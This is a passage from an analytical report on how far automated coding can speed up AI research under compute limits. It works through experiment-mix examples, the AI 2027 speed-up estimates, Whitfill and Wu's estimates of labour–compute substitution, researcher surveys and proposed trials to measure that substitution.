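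Even when a run goes well, chips lose time waiting for data or for each other, and better code raises the share of time they spend calculating. METR (2026) mentions that two AI systems, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, sped up kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. How much faster code can get depends on how much work people have already put into it. Mythos Preview achieved its 52-fold speed-up on a test program that had a lot of room for improvement. People had already been reducing the time of the NanoGPT speedrun for almost two years when GPT-5.5 contributed to it. The contest's maintainer's favourite of its contributions was a faster way of loading data, which saved about 0.4%.

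Running smaller experiments is a more promising way to save compute. According to Forethought's interviewees, coding time usually limits small experiments more than compute does, so automated coding would let teams run many more of them. But some methods work only at a large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on GPT-2 might have dropped one of the field's most useful methods.

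One experiment can test several changes at once. Suppose a team wants to test three changes, and needs four runs with each change and four without it to distinguish its effect from random variation. Testing one change at a time takes 16 runs: four of the original program and four for each change. If the code has a separate switch for every change, the team can instead run each of the eight combinations once. Each change is then on in four runs and off in four, so eight runs measure the effects as precisely as 16 would, provided the changes do not interact strongly. However, this requires a more complicated program.

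Fast coding also makes it worthwhile to move chips to the best project. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a team that normally gets 20% of a company's compute. Giving it all the chips today, five times its usual share, might make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do minor work while the team wrote its next experiment. If the next experiment were ready within minutes, the speedup could be much closer to 5 times. Companies can reassign chips quickly. OpenAI shifted most of its freed capacity between models within a week in August 2026, although security restrictions prompted the move.

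The remaining possibility is to run experiments that used to take too long to program. A small example shows how large this effect could be and why it is hard to predict.

### Two kinds of experiment

A team has 100 units of compute and 100 hours of coding time. Type A experiments reuse the existing program in a large run. Type B experiments are small tests that need a lot of new software.

| | Value | Compute | Coding hours | Value per unit of compute | Value per coding hour |
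|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Type B | 9 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 0.45 |

If the team runs only type A, it can afford ten experiments, worth 100 in total, and half its coding time goes unused. The best mix uses up both budgets with 9.2 experiments of type A and 2.7 of type B, for a total value of about 116. (The fractions are averages over many such budgets.)

Now coding becomes ten times faster. The old mix of experiments already used all the compute, so the team can gain only by changing the mix. Type B is worth three times as much per unit of compute as type A, and the team now has time to program it, so it switches entirely to type B. It runs 33.3 experiments worth a combined 300, which is 2.6 times the old total. This takes only 67 of its 100 hours, so a coding speed-up of 6.7 would have been enough, and a larger one adds nothing.

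This assumes the team has at least 34 good type B ideas. If it has only ten, it runs those with 30 units of compute and spends the other 70 on seven type A experiments. The total is 160, a gain of 1.4.

| Coding speed-up | Value with unlimited B ideas | Gain | Value with ten B ideas | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 1 | 116 | 1 |
| 2 | 149 | 1.28 | 149 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 214 | 1.84 | 160 | 1.38 |
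| 6.7 | 300 | 2.58 | 160 | 1.38 |
| 10 or more | 300 | 2.58 | 160 | 1.38 |

With no B ideas at all, the team would get 100 both before and after, so faster coding would gain it nothing. The gain therefore depends on how many good experiments the team has held back because they take too much work to code. Two companies with the same chips, staff and agents could gain very different amounts. They could not tell from early results which case they are in, because the two columns of gains are identical until coding is about 2.35 times as fast.

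The example also complicates Kwa's suggestion that code nobody would have written before AI might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. By hand, an hour spent coding type B yields 22.5% of what an hour on type A yields, so type B looks almost as marginal, but it is by far the better use of chips. This argument applies only to code that runs experiments or reduces the compute they need, which excludes, for example, a web page for browsing results.

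Faster coding also raises the value of compute. One more unit of compute would have added 0.84 to the team's total at the start, but adds 3 after the switch to type B. A company in this position would want to buy more chips because its coding had improved, even though its experiments had become smaller.

People still have to interpret the results. The old mix contained about 12 experiments and the new one contains 33. If the team can interpret only 12, the best it can do with fast coding is about 117, which is practically no gain. If it can interpret 24, it gets 220, a 1.9-fold gain.

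In early 2024, Eli Lifland programmed a more detailed model similar to this example. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, and its own expected gain in efficiency. Ten research teams pick from the pool, and AI gradually speeds up every step except the run. However, teams rank experiments by the gain per hour of their own work, so the model does not capture teams deliberately switching to experiments that use less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the approach promising but had not explored it in detail.

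### *AI 2027*'s fivefold estimate

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the combined effect of such savings for an AI they called a *superhuman coder*. It completes coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5% of the company's compute can run 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. People still choose most of the experiments and interpret the results. The table shows their ranges alongside the closest estimates from Forethought's March 2024 interviews, which are for AI that does all the work, not only the coding.

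| Source of the gain | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Forethought's five interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the best project | 1.5 to 3 | From no real effect to 10–100 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | From 1.05 to 10 |
| Less waste (bugs, monitoring, utilisation) | 1.2 to 2 | From 1.05 to 2–5, for bugs alone |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | From 1.1 to 2–5, for better design |
| Lost diversity, because all the agents are copies | 0.8 to 1 | Not asked |
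| Total | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a forecast of 5 for what this report calls the research speed-up, though they called it "just a guess". They thought it might be too low because it leaves out other uses of the coder, such as building better training environments. It might be too high if thinking and planning held research back sooner than they expected.

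Agents would have to save a sixth of the compute now spent on experiments to reach a factor of 1.2 from less waste alone, and half of it to reach a factor of 2. The lower factor is easy to believe, but the higher one implies that AI companies now waste at least half of their compute for experiments, which is one of their most expensive resources.

The largest factor, moving compute between projects, requires projects to differ greatly in value. Suppose five projects share the chips equally and each would speed up in proportion to its compute. Putting all the chips into the best project then multiplies total output by the ratio of that project's value to the average. For a factor of 3, the best project must be worth three times the average and stay that good with five times the chips, and managers must know which one it is. One of Forethought's interviewees thought better allocation would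 hardly matter, partly because companies already work hard at it.

### Counting the same saving twice

The total of 5.8 is the product of the geometric midpoints of the five ranges. Multiplying is correct only if no saving reduces another. Suppose a quarter of all compute goes to runs with bugs. Either checking the code beforehand or stopping bad runs immediately could save that quarter, for a gain of 1.33. Multiplying the two gains gives 1.78, but doing both still gives only 1.33, because they save the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this particular mistake by putting both under "less waste".

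Their other categories overlap more. When the team in the example switched from type A to type B, the average experiment shrank from 8.4 units of compute to 3. One could credit the gain of 2.6 either to smaller experiments or to moving compute to the work with the highest return. Listing both and multiplying them would count the same gain twice and give 6.7. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "smaller experiments" category explicitly includes investing more in research that needs little compute, which is also a way of moving resources to better projects.

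Savings can also combine to more than their product. For example, small and large runs might each take half the compute, with bugs wasting half the compute in small runs and large runs twice as big as they need to be. Fixing either problem alone would multiply output by 1.33, and the product is again 1.78, but fixing both would halve the compute needed and so double output. Overlap between savings seems the more likely problem for *AI 2027*, but nobody has measured it.

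The interval of 3.4 to 10 follows if each range is a 90% interval and the errors in the five guesses are unrelated. But the same two people made all five guesses, and if they were too optimistic about one, they were probably too optimistic about others. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be 1.9 to 18.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tested the method by comparing the interviewees' separate factors, which typically multiplied to about 14, with the same people's direct estimates of overall progress, which centred on about 5. Part of the gap arises because the direct estimates include progress from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland double these estimates to get software progress alone, which leaves 14 against 10. The individual answers are more worrying. One researcher expected progress to go 20 times as fast but gave factors with a product between 400 and 20,000. Another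 expected three years of progress in one year but gave factors that multiply to only about 1.5.

They also applied the method to their next milestone, an AI that matches the best human researchers in every part of the work, and got a speed-up of 417. Two methods that relied more on surveys gave 24 and 26, so they dropped the 417 and forecast 25. They had no second method to compare with for the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because they now expect smaller research speed-ups before that point.

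A forecaster can make the same mistake with σ, the elasticity between labour and compute. Companies replace compute with labour by checking code more carefully, running smaller tests and so on, so an estimate of σ based on how they respond to the prices of chips and staff already includes those savings. With researchers ten times as fast, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a research speed-up of 3.5. Multiplying this by *AI 2027*'s middle values for smaller experiments and less waste, about 1.55 each, would give 8.5 but count the same substitution twice. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this because their estimate for the coder uses no elasticity, but anyone who combines their factors with a CES or Cobb-Douglas formula would count the savings twice.

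An extra factor is justified only for savings that the original estimate could not have included. For example, an exponent estimated from payroll would not include the time saved by having the next experiment ready within minutes, because hiring more people does not make any one of them that fast. Greenblatt's exponent already applies to speed, so adding a factor for quick launches would count the same saving twice.

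Even if we avoid double counting, σ does not reliably predict the effect of large changes. In the two-experiment example, 1% faster coding at first adds 0.28% to the total. A Cobb-Douglas formula with an exponent of 0.28 then predicts that coding ten times as fast would multiply the total by 1.9. The true multiple is 2.6 if there are plenty of type B ideas and 1.4 if there are ten. This is one reason to agree with Davidson, who argues in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks that estimates of ρ from the wider economy are only weak evidence about AI research.

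### The compute that coding agents use

Agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, researchers named this as a possible obstacle to automation, particularly if agents ran their own experiments.

At OpenAI, the cost of running agents still seems small next to the company's total compute. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most still use them hesitantly. Because use is so uneven, the mean cost per researcher is far above the median. OpenAI's figures are $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 at the threshold of the top tenth. If spending is lognormal, as skewed quantities often are, these imply a mean of about $3,800. For an illustrative research organisation of 1,000 people, that comes to about $940 million over 250 working days. This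 is roughly 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, compared with the 5% set aside in *AI 2027*. The real share is probably lower because the estimate uses the prices that customers pay.

But agent use at OpenAI has been growing much faster than its supply of chips. If agent use tripled twice more with no new compute, that 2% would rise to about 17%. If all of it came out of experiments, leaving them with 17% fewer chips, research under Greenblatt's formula would be about 8% slower than the gain in labour alone would suggest. That loss is modest, and the company could limit it by rationing its agents.

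The loss can matter more for experiments that need a lot of code and little compute. In METR (2026)'s NanoGPT runs, the agents' own computation made up roughly 10% to 30% of the cost of most runs. If type B experiments had the same proportions, each would use 3.3 to 4.3 units of compute instead of 3. The yield would fall from 300 to between 210 and 270, and the gain from 2.6 to between 1.8 and 2.3. If the agents' work took another 4.7 units per type B experiment, running only type B would be no better than the original mix.

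Agents may also use experiment compute badly. METR gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs, the chips commonly used for AI, and up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, mostly small adjustments to its settings. METR retested the results to remove lucky measurements and found that GPT-5.5 had made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from two older models were only noise. Two of the most productive human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across their records. They and others mostly tried ideas on a single GPU and used a full machine only for final tests. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

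The agents thus used compute to make up for a lack of good ideas, which is nearly the opposite of what the savings described above require. METR thinks a better setup would cut the agents' costs considerably, but doubts it would make the final program much faster.

### Experiments that used to be too laborious

Several cases since the start of 2026 look like the type B experiments in the example, though none includes a comparison with what the same researchers would have done without agents.

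Willison (2026) quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck, an OpenAI researcher who spent $10,000 on automating research with Codex. To prepare an experiment in an unfamiliar area, Codex reads colleagues' discussions, finds their unfinished code and picks out the useful changes. It then sets up the experiment, including many settings that would have taken D'Oosterlinck much more effort to choose. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, $10,000 buys about 67 hours of work, so the agents would pay for themselves if they saved more time than that. This calculation leaves out what a researcher would learn from reading up on the area.

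Anthropic reports a larger project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. A person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to work that many hours, which is a long time for one such question. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the scoring. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, a weakness that limits small experiments in general.

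SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, had an agent improve a small training program on 16 GPUs. The agent ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, each using about eight minutes of one GPU's time, and reduced the model's prediction error by 2.87%. Even at five minutes each, programming the 910 variants would take a person 76 hours, so nobody would have done this by hand. However, all the experiments were variations on a single file, and a person might have reached the same result with far fewer. Outside AI research, Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* describes a similar search through possible programs for scientific problems, which cuts months of exploration to hours or days.

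These cases show that cheap code makes new experiments practical. They are weaker evidence that there are many valuable ones, because companies publicise their successes and the most impressive results come from problems with a clear score. Data on compute per experiment would be more informative. In the two-experiment example, compute per experiment falls by almost two thirds when coding becomes cheap, while the total value rises. OpenAI has published the growth in experiments per researcher but not how much compute each experiment uses.

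## How far labour can stand in for compute

The elasticity σ measures how far labour can replace compute in research, and any value below 1 caps the speed of research on a fixed number of chips. The only direct estimates for leading AI companies fall on both sides of 1, although they come from the same data.

### Two estimates from one dataset

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. Their equation is

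ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This equation is the earlier definition of σ in logarithms. It assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, and that AI supplied no research labour before 2025.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each company has its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between companies. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

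A second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of such experiments as research compute divided by training compute, which adds a term to the equation:

ln(compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

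The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is now −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

An invented example shows how one history can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay level while the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company ends up using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by two factors of ten while its price has fallen by one, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per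 researcher as before, despite the higher price, so σ measured in these experiments is 0.

The two versions give very different results. With equal weights on labour and compute, if σ is 2.58, ten times the labour makes research 4.6 times as fast and a thousand times the labour makes it 330 times as fast. If σ is 0, neither increase speeds up research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the pessimistic case. It treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, mainly because this is plausible and simplifies the forecast. Automated coding therefore adds nothing to algorithmic progress in this model, however fast it gets. Because the model assumes this result, the forecast isn't evidence about σ.

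### Why the data cannot decide

Whitfill and Wu repeated their estimates in several ways. The figures in brackets are standard errors that allow for errors in the data, except in the last row, for which the paper reports only ordinary standard errors.

| Variation | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
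| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Pricing compute differently is enough to turn labour and compute from strong substitutes into weak complements, because the estimate of 0.89 is below 1. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but that holds only for the right-hand column. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.7, which includes almost every position in the debate.

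The weakest variable is research compute, which no company publishes year by year. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. But outsiders know very little about the true ratio. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which leaves roughly nine times as much for everything else, a ratio about 27 times higher. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true one stayed the same, because the constant term would absorb the error, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

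The problem is worst for the near-frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by construction, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving a comparison of headcount with relative prices for a given amount of training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that when researchers became 10% more expensive relative to chips, companies had about 1% more staff. That is little evidence of whether researchers can make up for missing experiments.

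In the data, the quantity the equation explains is calculated from training compute. This also undermines a reason for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to it should not change σ. But any error in the training compute figures can shift the estimate of σ even if that version is correct.

The raw-compute version has its own problem because everything in it moved in the same direction for ten years. Chips became cheaper, companies learned that larger models work better, and investors gave those companies more money. All of this raised compute per researcher, and the whole rise is attributed to prices in the equation. Whitfill and Wu tried to isolate the effect of prices by using local wages for skilled workers, which should affect a company's mix of inputs only through what it pays its staff.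 But local wages also rise over time, so this does not remove the common trend.

Software progress also biases the raw-compute estimate. If better algorithms let a chip do more experimental work each year, the price of experiments has fallen faster than the price of chips, and correcting for this moves the estimate towards 1. If efficiency improved as fast as chips became cheaper relative to wages, the correction would halve the estimate's distance from 1, lowering it from 2.58 to 1.79. This correction alone cannot push the estimate below 1, but it makes strong substitution less likely.

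These estimates rest on four companies and an invented series for the key input, so they should hardly change anyone's existing view about σ. They are mainly useful for showing that the answer depends on whether research needs compute as such or experiments near the frontier.

### The comparison with manufacturing

Without good data on AI, one can borrow a value from elsewhere for how easily labour substitutes for compute. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* does this to assess a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. The better software lets the company run more AI systems, which then improve the software again. Epoch AI had earlier found that this loop was about as likely as not to accelerate if research effort were the only input.

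The article argues that research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. The match is less close if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess elsewhere. To gauge the strength of the bottleneck, the article cites a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, Epoch AI expects the loop to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. In the CES formula with equal weights, the same value caps research at about 5 times today's pace.

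The article also notes that better programming libraries and AI tools have already automated much of the coding in research without an explosion of progress. It acknowledges that this concerns how research tasks depend on each other, rather than how labour and compute do. It describes all the evidence as low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

Tom Davidson, replying in Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, accepts that 0.7 is typical of economic estimates of σ, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87, but disputes that they apply to AI research. Some of his objections, such as the general difficulty of measuring σ, are only reasons to trust the estimates less, while others are reasons to expect a higher value.

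Most studies measure σ soon after the mix of inputs changes, and studies over longer periods find higher values. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms eventually invent methods suited to whatever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. In the last section's two-experiment example, the team saved compute by switching to experiments that need more code, but once it had switched completely, further increases in coding speed didn't help. A high long-run σ requires researchers to keep finding more labour-intensive methods that work, and testing those methods takes experiments, which use compute.

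Another objection is that factories in these studies added workers, whereas AI could also make the workforce faster and more intelligent. This is a good reason to expect more from fully automated research than from hiring, but a weaker reason to expect much from automated coding, which speeds up one part of the job while people still choose and interpret the experiments.

Davidson also questions whether compute is the fixed input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. If software progress multiplies labour and experiments equally, neither holds back the other, and σ no longer determines whether the loop accelerates. The obvious objection is that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, and their number stays the same because better algorithms also make the frontier run more capable.

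Davidson responds that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. He also argues that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments. This history is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against moderate values, because research labour grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. The leading companies' compute may also have kept up with their training runs better than the world's supply did.

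His last objection is that the CES formula describes a process limited by its weakest part, while AI might improve by several independent routes, only one of which has to avoid the bottleneck. One possible route is fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, which one of Forethought's interviewees said uses a small fraction of compute and is limited more by talent. Better prompts and supporting software may be another. It is unclear how far such routes can go before they too need a more capable underlying model.

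Davidson thinks ρ lies between −0.2 and 0 (σ between about 0.83 and 1), partly because he judges low ceilings implausible. He bases that judgement on a list of possible savings much like the one in *AI 2027*, so the two are not independent evidence. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Applying the manufacturing value directly would suggest a lower chance.

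### Slow companies and an abacus

Another approach is to ask what would happen with much less labour. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland) compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
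| Ability | All at today's median for a leading company | Similar to a leading company today | All among the world's best |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if losing so much labour would slow progress that much, gaining a comparable amount should speed it up about as much. He expects AutomatedCorp, a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

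This symmetry does not hold under the CES formula. Suppose we count only the fiftyfold difference in time, treat it as a fiftyfold difference in labour, and give labour and compute equal weights at NormalCorp.

| | Slower with a fiftieth of the labour | Faster with 50 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | 14 times | 3.5 times |

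So someone can agree that SlowCorp would be ten times slower and still expect less than a fivefold gain from AutomatedCorp's speed. The intuition about SlowCorp does not determine σ. The gain depends on whether today's companies happen to be near the point where extra labour stops helping.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that it would be a strange coincidence if extra labour stopped helping much at just the level we have now. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. For the aliens, moving from their own NormalCorp to an automated company would resemble our move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that more labour could hardly help them, and we have no particular reason to think our position is different. This argument is stronger against a limit on labour's contribution borrowed from general economics than against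 one based on direct evidence that AI researchers already wait for chips.

They also discuss several ways the comparison could be lopsided. People get less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week, because starting a project takes time. A few excellent researchers may matter more than a company full of them. Companies may also have hired staff to suit the compute they own, so a sudden change in either direction would leave labour and compute badly matched. SlowCorp would have more than 600,000 chips for each researcher and no established way to use them. A company that had always been so short of labour would have built automatic searches to keep its chips busy, so it would be less than ten times slower.

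The abacus argument reverses the inputs. Imagine that today's AI researchers have no computer except an abacus. If they applied the CES formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, they would conclude that modern data centres could make their research at most about 6 times as fast, which is absurd. Davidson answers that they would not use equal weights, because it would be obvious that another researcher would add almost nothing and another computer a great deal. With a weight of 0.001 on labour, the maximum speed-up from compute would be about 30 million times.

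The formula can therefore handle the abacus case, but only if its weights change with the starting point. Past growth in labour and compute can be used to check whether they change plausibly. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom. If labour grew by about three orders of magnitude, compute per unit of labour rose roughly 10,000-fold. If labour and compute also matter equally today, a ρ of −0.4 implies that labour's weight in 2012 was only 2.4%, so doubling the number of researchers would have made almost no difference. With ρ at −0.2, the weight would have been 14%, which is easier to believe. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would have been 50%, the same as today.

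This is evidence against a low σ between labour and raw compute, as Davidson accepts. It is much weaker evidence if the second input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. If labour has grown tenfold relative to such experiments, then with ρ at −0.4 labour's weight has fallen from about 72% to 50%, which is not implausible. The interpretation of both the thought experiments and the company data therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments far below the frontier, which remains unresolved.

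### What researchers say

People who run these experiments have a better view of the bottleneck than economists do, but few have given estimates. Most of the five researchers in Forethought's March 2024 interviews said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress even if fast AI copies of the staff did all the work. One said their company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. Another listed many possible improvements to data, architecture and training settings, but said testing each one would still require compute.

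Their answers about the pace of progress varied widely:

| Interviewee | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next three years' worth of progress, 3 for thirty years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for three years' worth, about 3 for ten years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for three years' worth, 5 to 10 for ten years' worth |

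Interviewees 1 and 5 expected a larger speed-up over longer periods, which is consistent with Jones's argument about reorganisation. Interviewee 4 expected a smaller one, which suggests that good ideas run out faster than companies adapt.

These answers imply rough values of σ. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the overall speed-ups to get software progress alone, so the central answer of about 5 becomes 10, and Forethought's summary range of 2 to 20 becomes 4 to 40. The scenario's 30 copies of each employee, at 30 times human speed, provide at most 900 times the labour. With equal weights, a research speed-up of 10 then implies a σ of about 0.83, while 4 implies about 0.7 and 40 implies slightly more than 1. The true values would be somewhat higher, because 30 copies help less than a thirtyfold increase in speed. The σ from the central answer is at the bottom of Davidson's range, and the lowest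 σ is close to the manufacturing value. However, Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

"Run time" also covers two limits, the backlog of runs waiting for chips and the time a single run needs. Buying more chips shrinks the backlog but may not shorten a single run. The elasticity σ describes only the shortage of chips. If the main limit is how long each run takes, even a company with plenty of compute would gain less from faster coding than the formula predicts.

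For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls that asked about compute more directly. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent said ten times the compute would make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, probably towards the upper end. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of their current compute.

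In the Slack answers, losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as would be expected if labour and compute were complements. A CES formula fits both medians if σ is about 0.63 and compute has a weight of only 12%. Because the weight is so low, the ceiling on research speed would still be about 38 times the present pace. So σ can be below the manufacturing value even when the ceiling is above the one Davidson calculates for −0.2. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on answers from only six people. If the second median had been 0.7 instead of 0.6, σ would be about 0.73.

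Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute than these respondents do. They lowered the respondents' 0.6 to 0.4 by judgement, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtyfold cut in compute. If a company's staff all worked 30 times as fast, each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, so research would go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). This implies an exponent on researcher speed of about 0.55, the same as Greenblatt's. With the unadjusted 0.6, the same steps would give a speed-up of about 14 and an exponent of 0.78, so adjusting the answer from six people halves the forecast speed-up.

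### Experiments that could measure σ

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to estimate σ. The most direct design would be to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. To measure substitution, the experiment also has to vary labour, for instance by allowing AI coding tools in half of the projects at each budget. Under Cobb-Douglas, the tools speed up research by the same factor whether compute is scarce or plentiful, but if labour and compute are complements, the tools help more when compute is plentiful.

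The difference in speed-up between smaller and larger compute budgets would be hard to detect. Suppose AI doubles researcher speed, the larger budget is four times the smaller one, and ρ is −0.4, with labour and compute weighted equally at the smaller budget. The tools then make research 1.38 times as fast with the smaller budget and 1.52 times as fast with the larger one. Research projects vary widely in how well they turn out. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7, a trial would need about 14,000 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a hundredfold gap between budgets, it would need about 1,800. AI companies are unlikely to randomise that many human projects, but they could give AI agents the same problem many times with different budgets.

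Scaling experiments would address whether methods that researchers discover in small training runs still help in larger ones, a question the other evidence leaves open. A team could collect such methods and test how many still help at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the size. If most do, then companies can replace near-frontier experiments with many small ones, and the optimistic estimates of σ become more credible. The largest tests would require nearly as much compute as a frontier run, so only a few companies could complete the series. Those companies almost certainly already have many such results from their own derisking runs.

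Sceptics object that researchers may learn little about full automation from tests on today's AI. Current agents often make quick progress on a problem and then stall, so doubling the agents' labour adds much less than doubling the human labour would. In METR's speedrun test, for example, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants for a gain of about 1%. In a trial with such agents, extra labour would soon stop helping, and researchers could mistake the agents' lack of ideas for a compute bottleneck. AI that could do every part of the research might not stall this way.

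This is a serious problem for predicting an intelligence explosion, but it matters much less for estimating the gain from automated coding, where people still supply the ideas. The relevant σ there is the one for today's researchers using today's tools, which a trial could measure now without extrapolating over a thousandfold increase in labour.

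## Choosing which experiments to run

Faster coding and more chips let a team run more experiments, but how much each one is worth depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to test and learning from the results. Some models therefore give taste its own term. In the AI Futures Model,

research speed = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the amount of experimental work a company gets through. The model calculates it with a CES formula that combines coding labour and experiment compute, so with a fixed stock of chips, extra coding labour can raise it only up to a limit. Taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is a separate multiplier, so doubling it doubles the speed of research even at a company where more coding would add almost nothing.

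### A ranked list of ideas

Suppose a team has sixteen ideas that each take the same compute to test. One is worth 16, two are worth 8 each, four are worth 4 each and nine are worth 1 each. The team doesn't know these values, so it ranks the ideas by judgement. The first four on its list turn out to be worth 16, 4, 4 and 1, and the next four are worth 8, 4, 1 and 1.

| How the team ranks its ideas | Value of four experiments | Value of eight experiments |
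|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 14 | 29 |
| By its own judgement | 25 | 39 |
| Perfectly | 36 | 49 |

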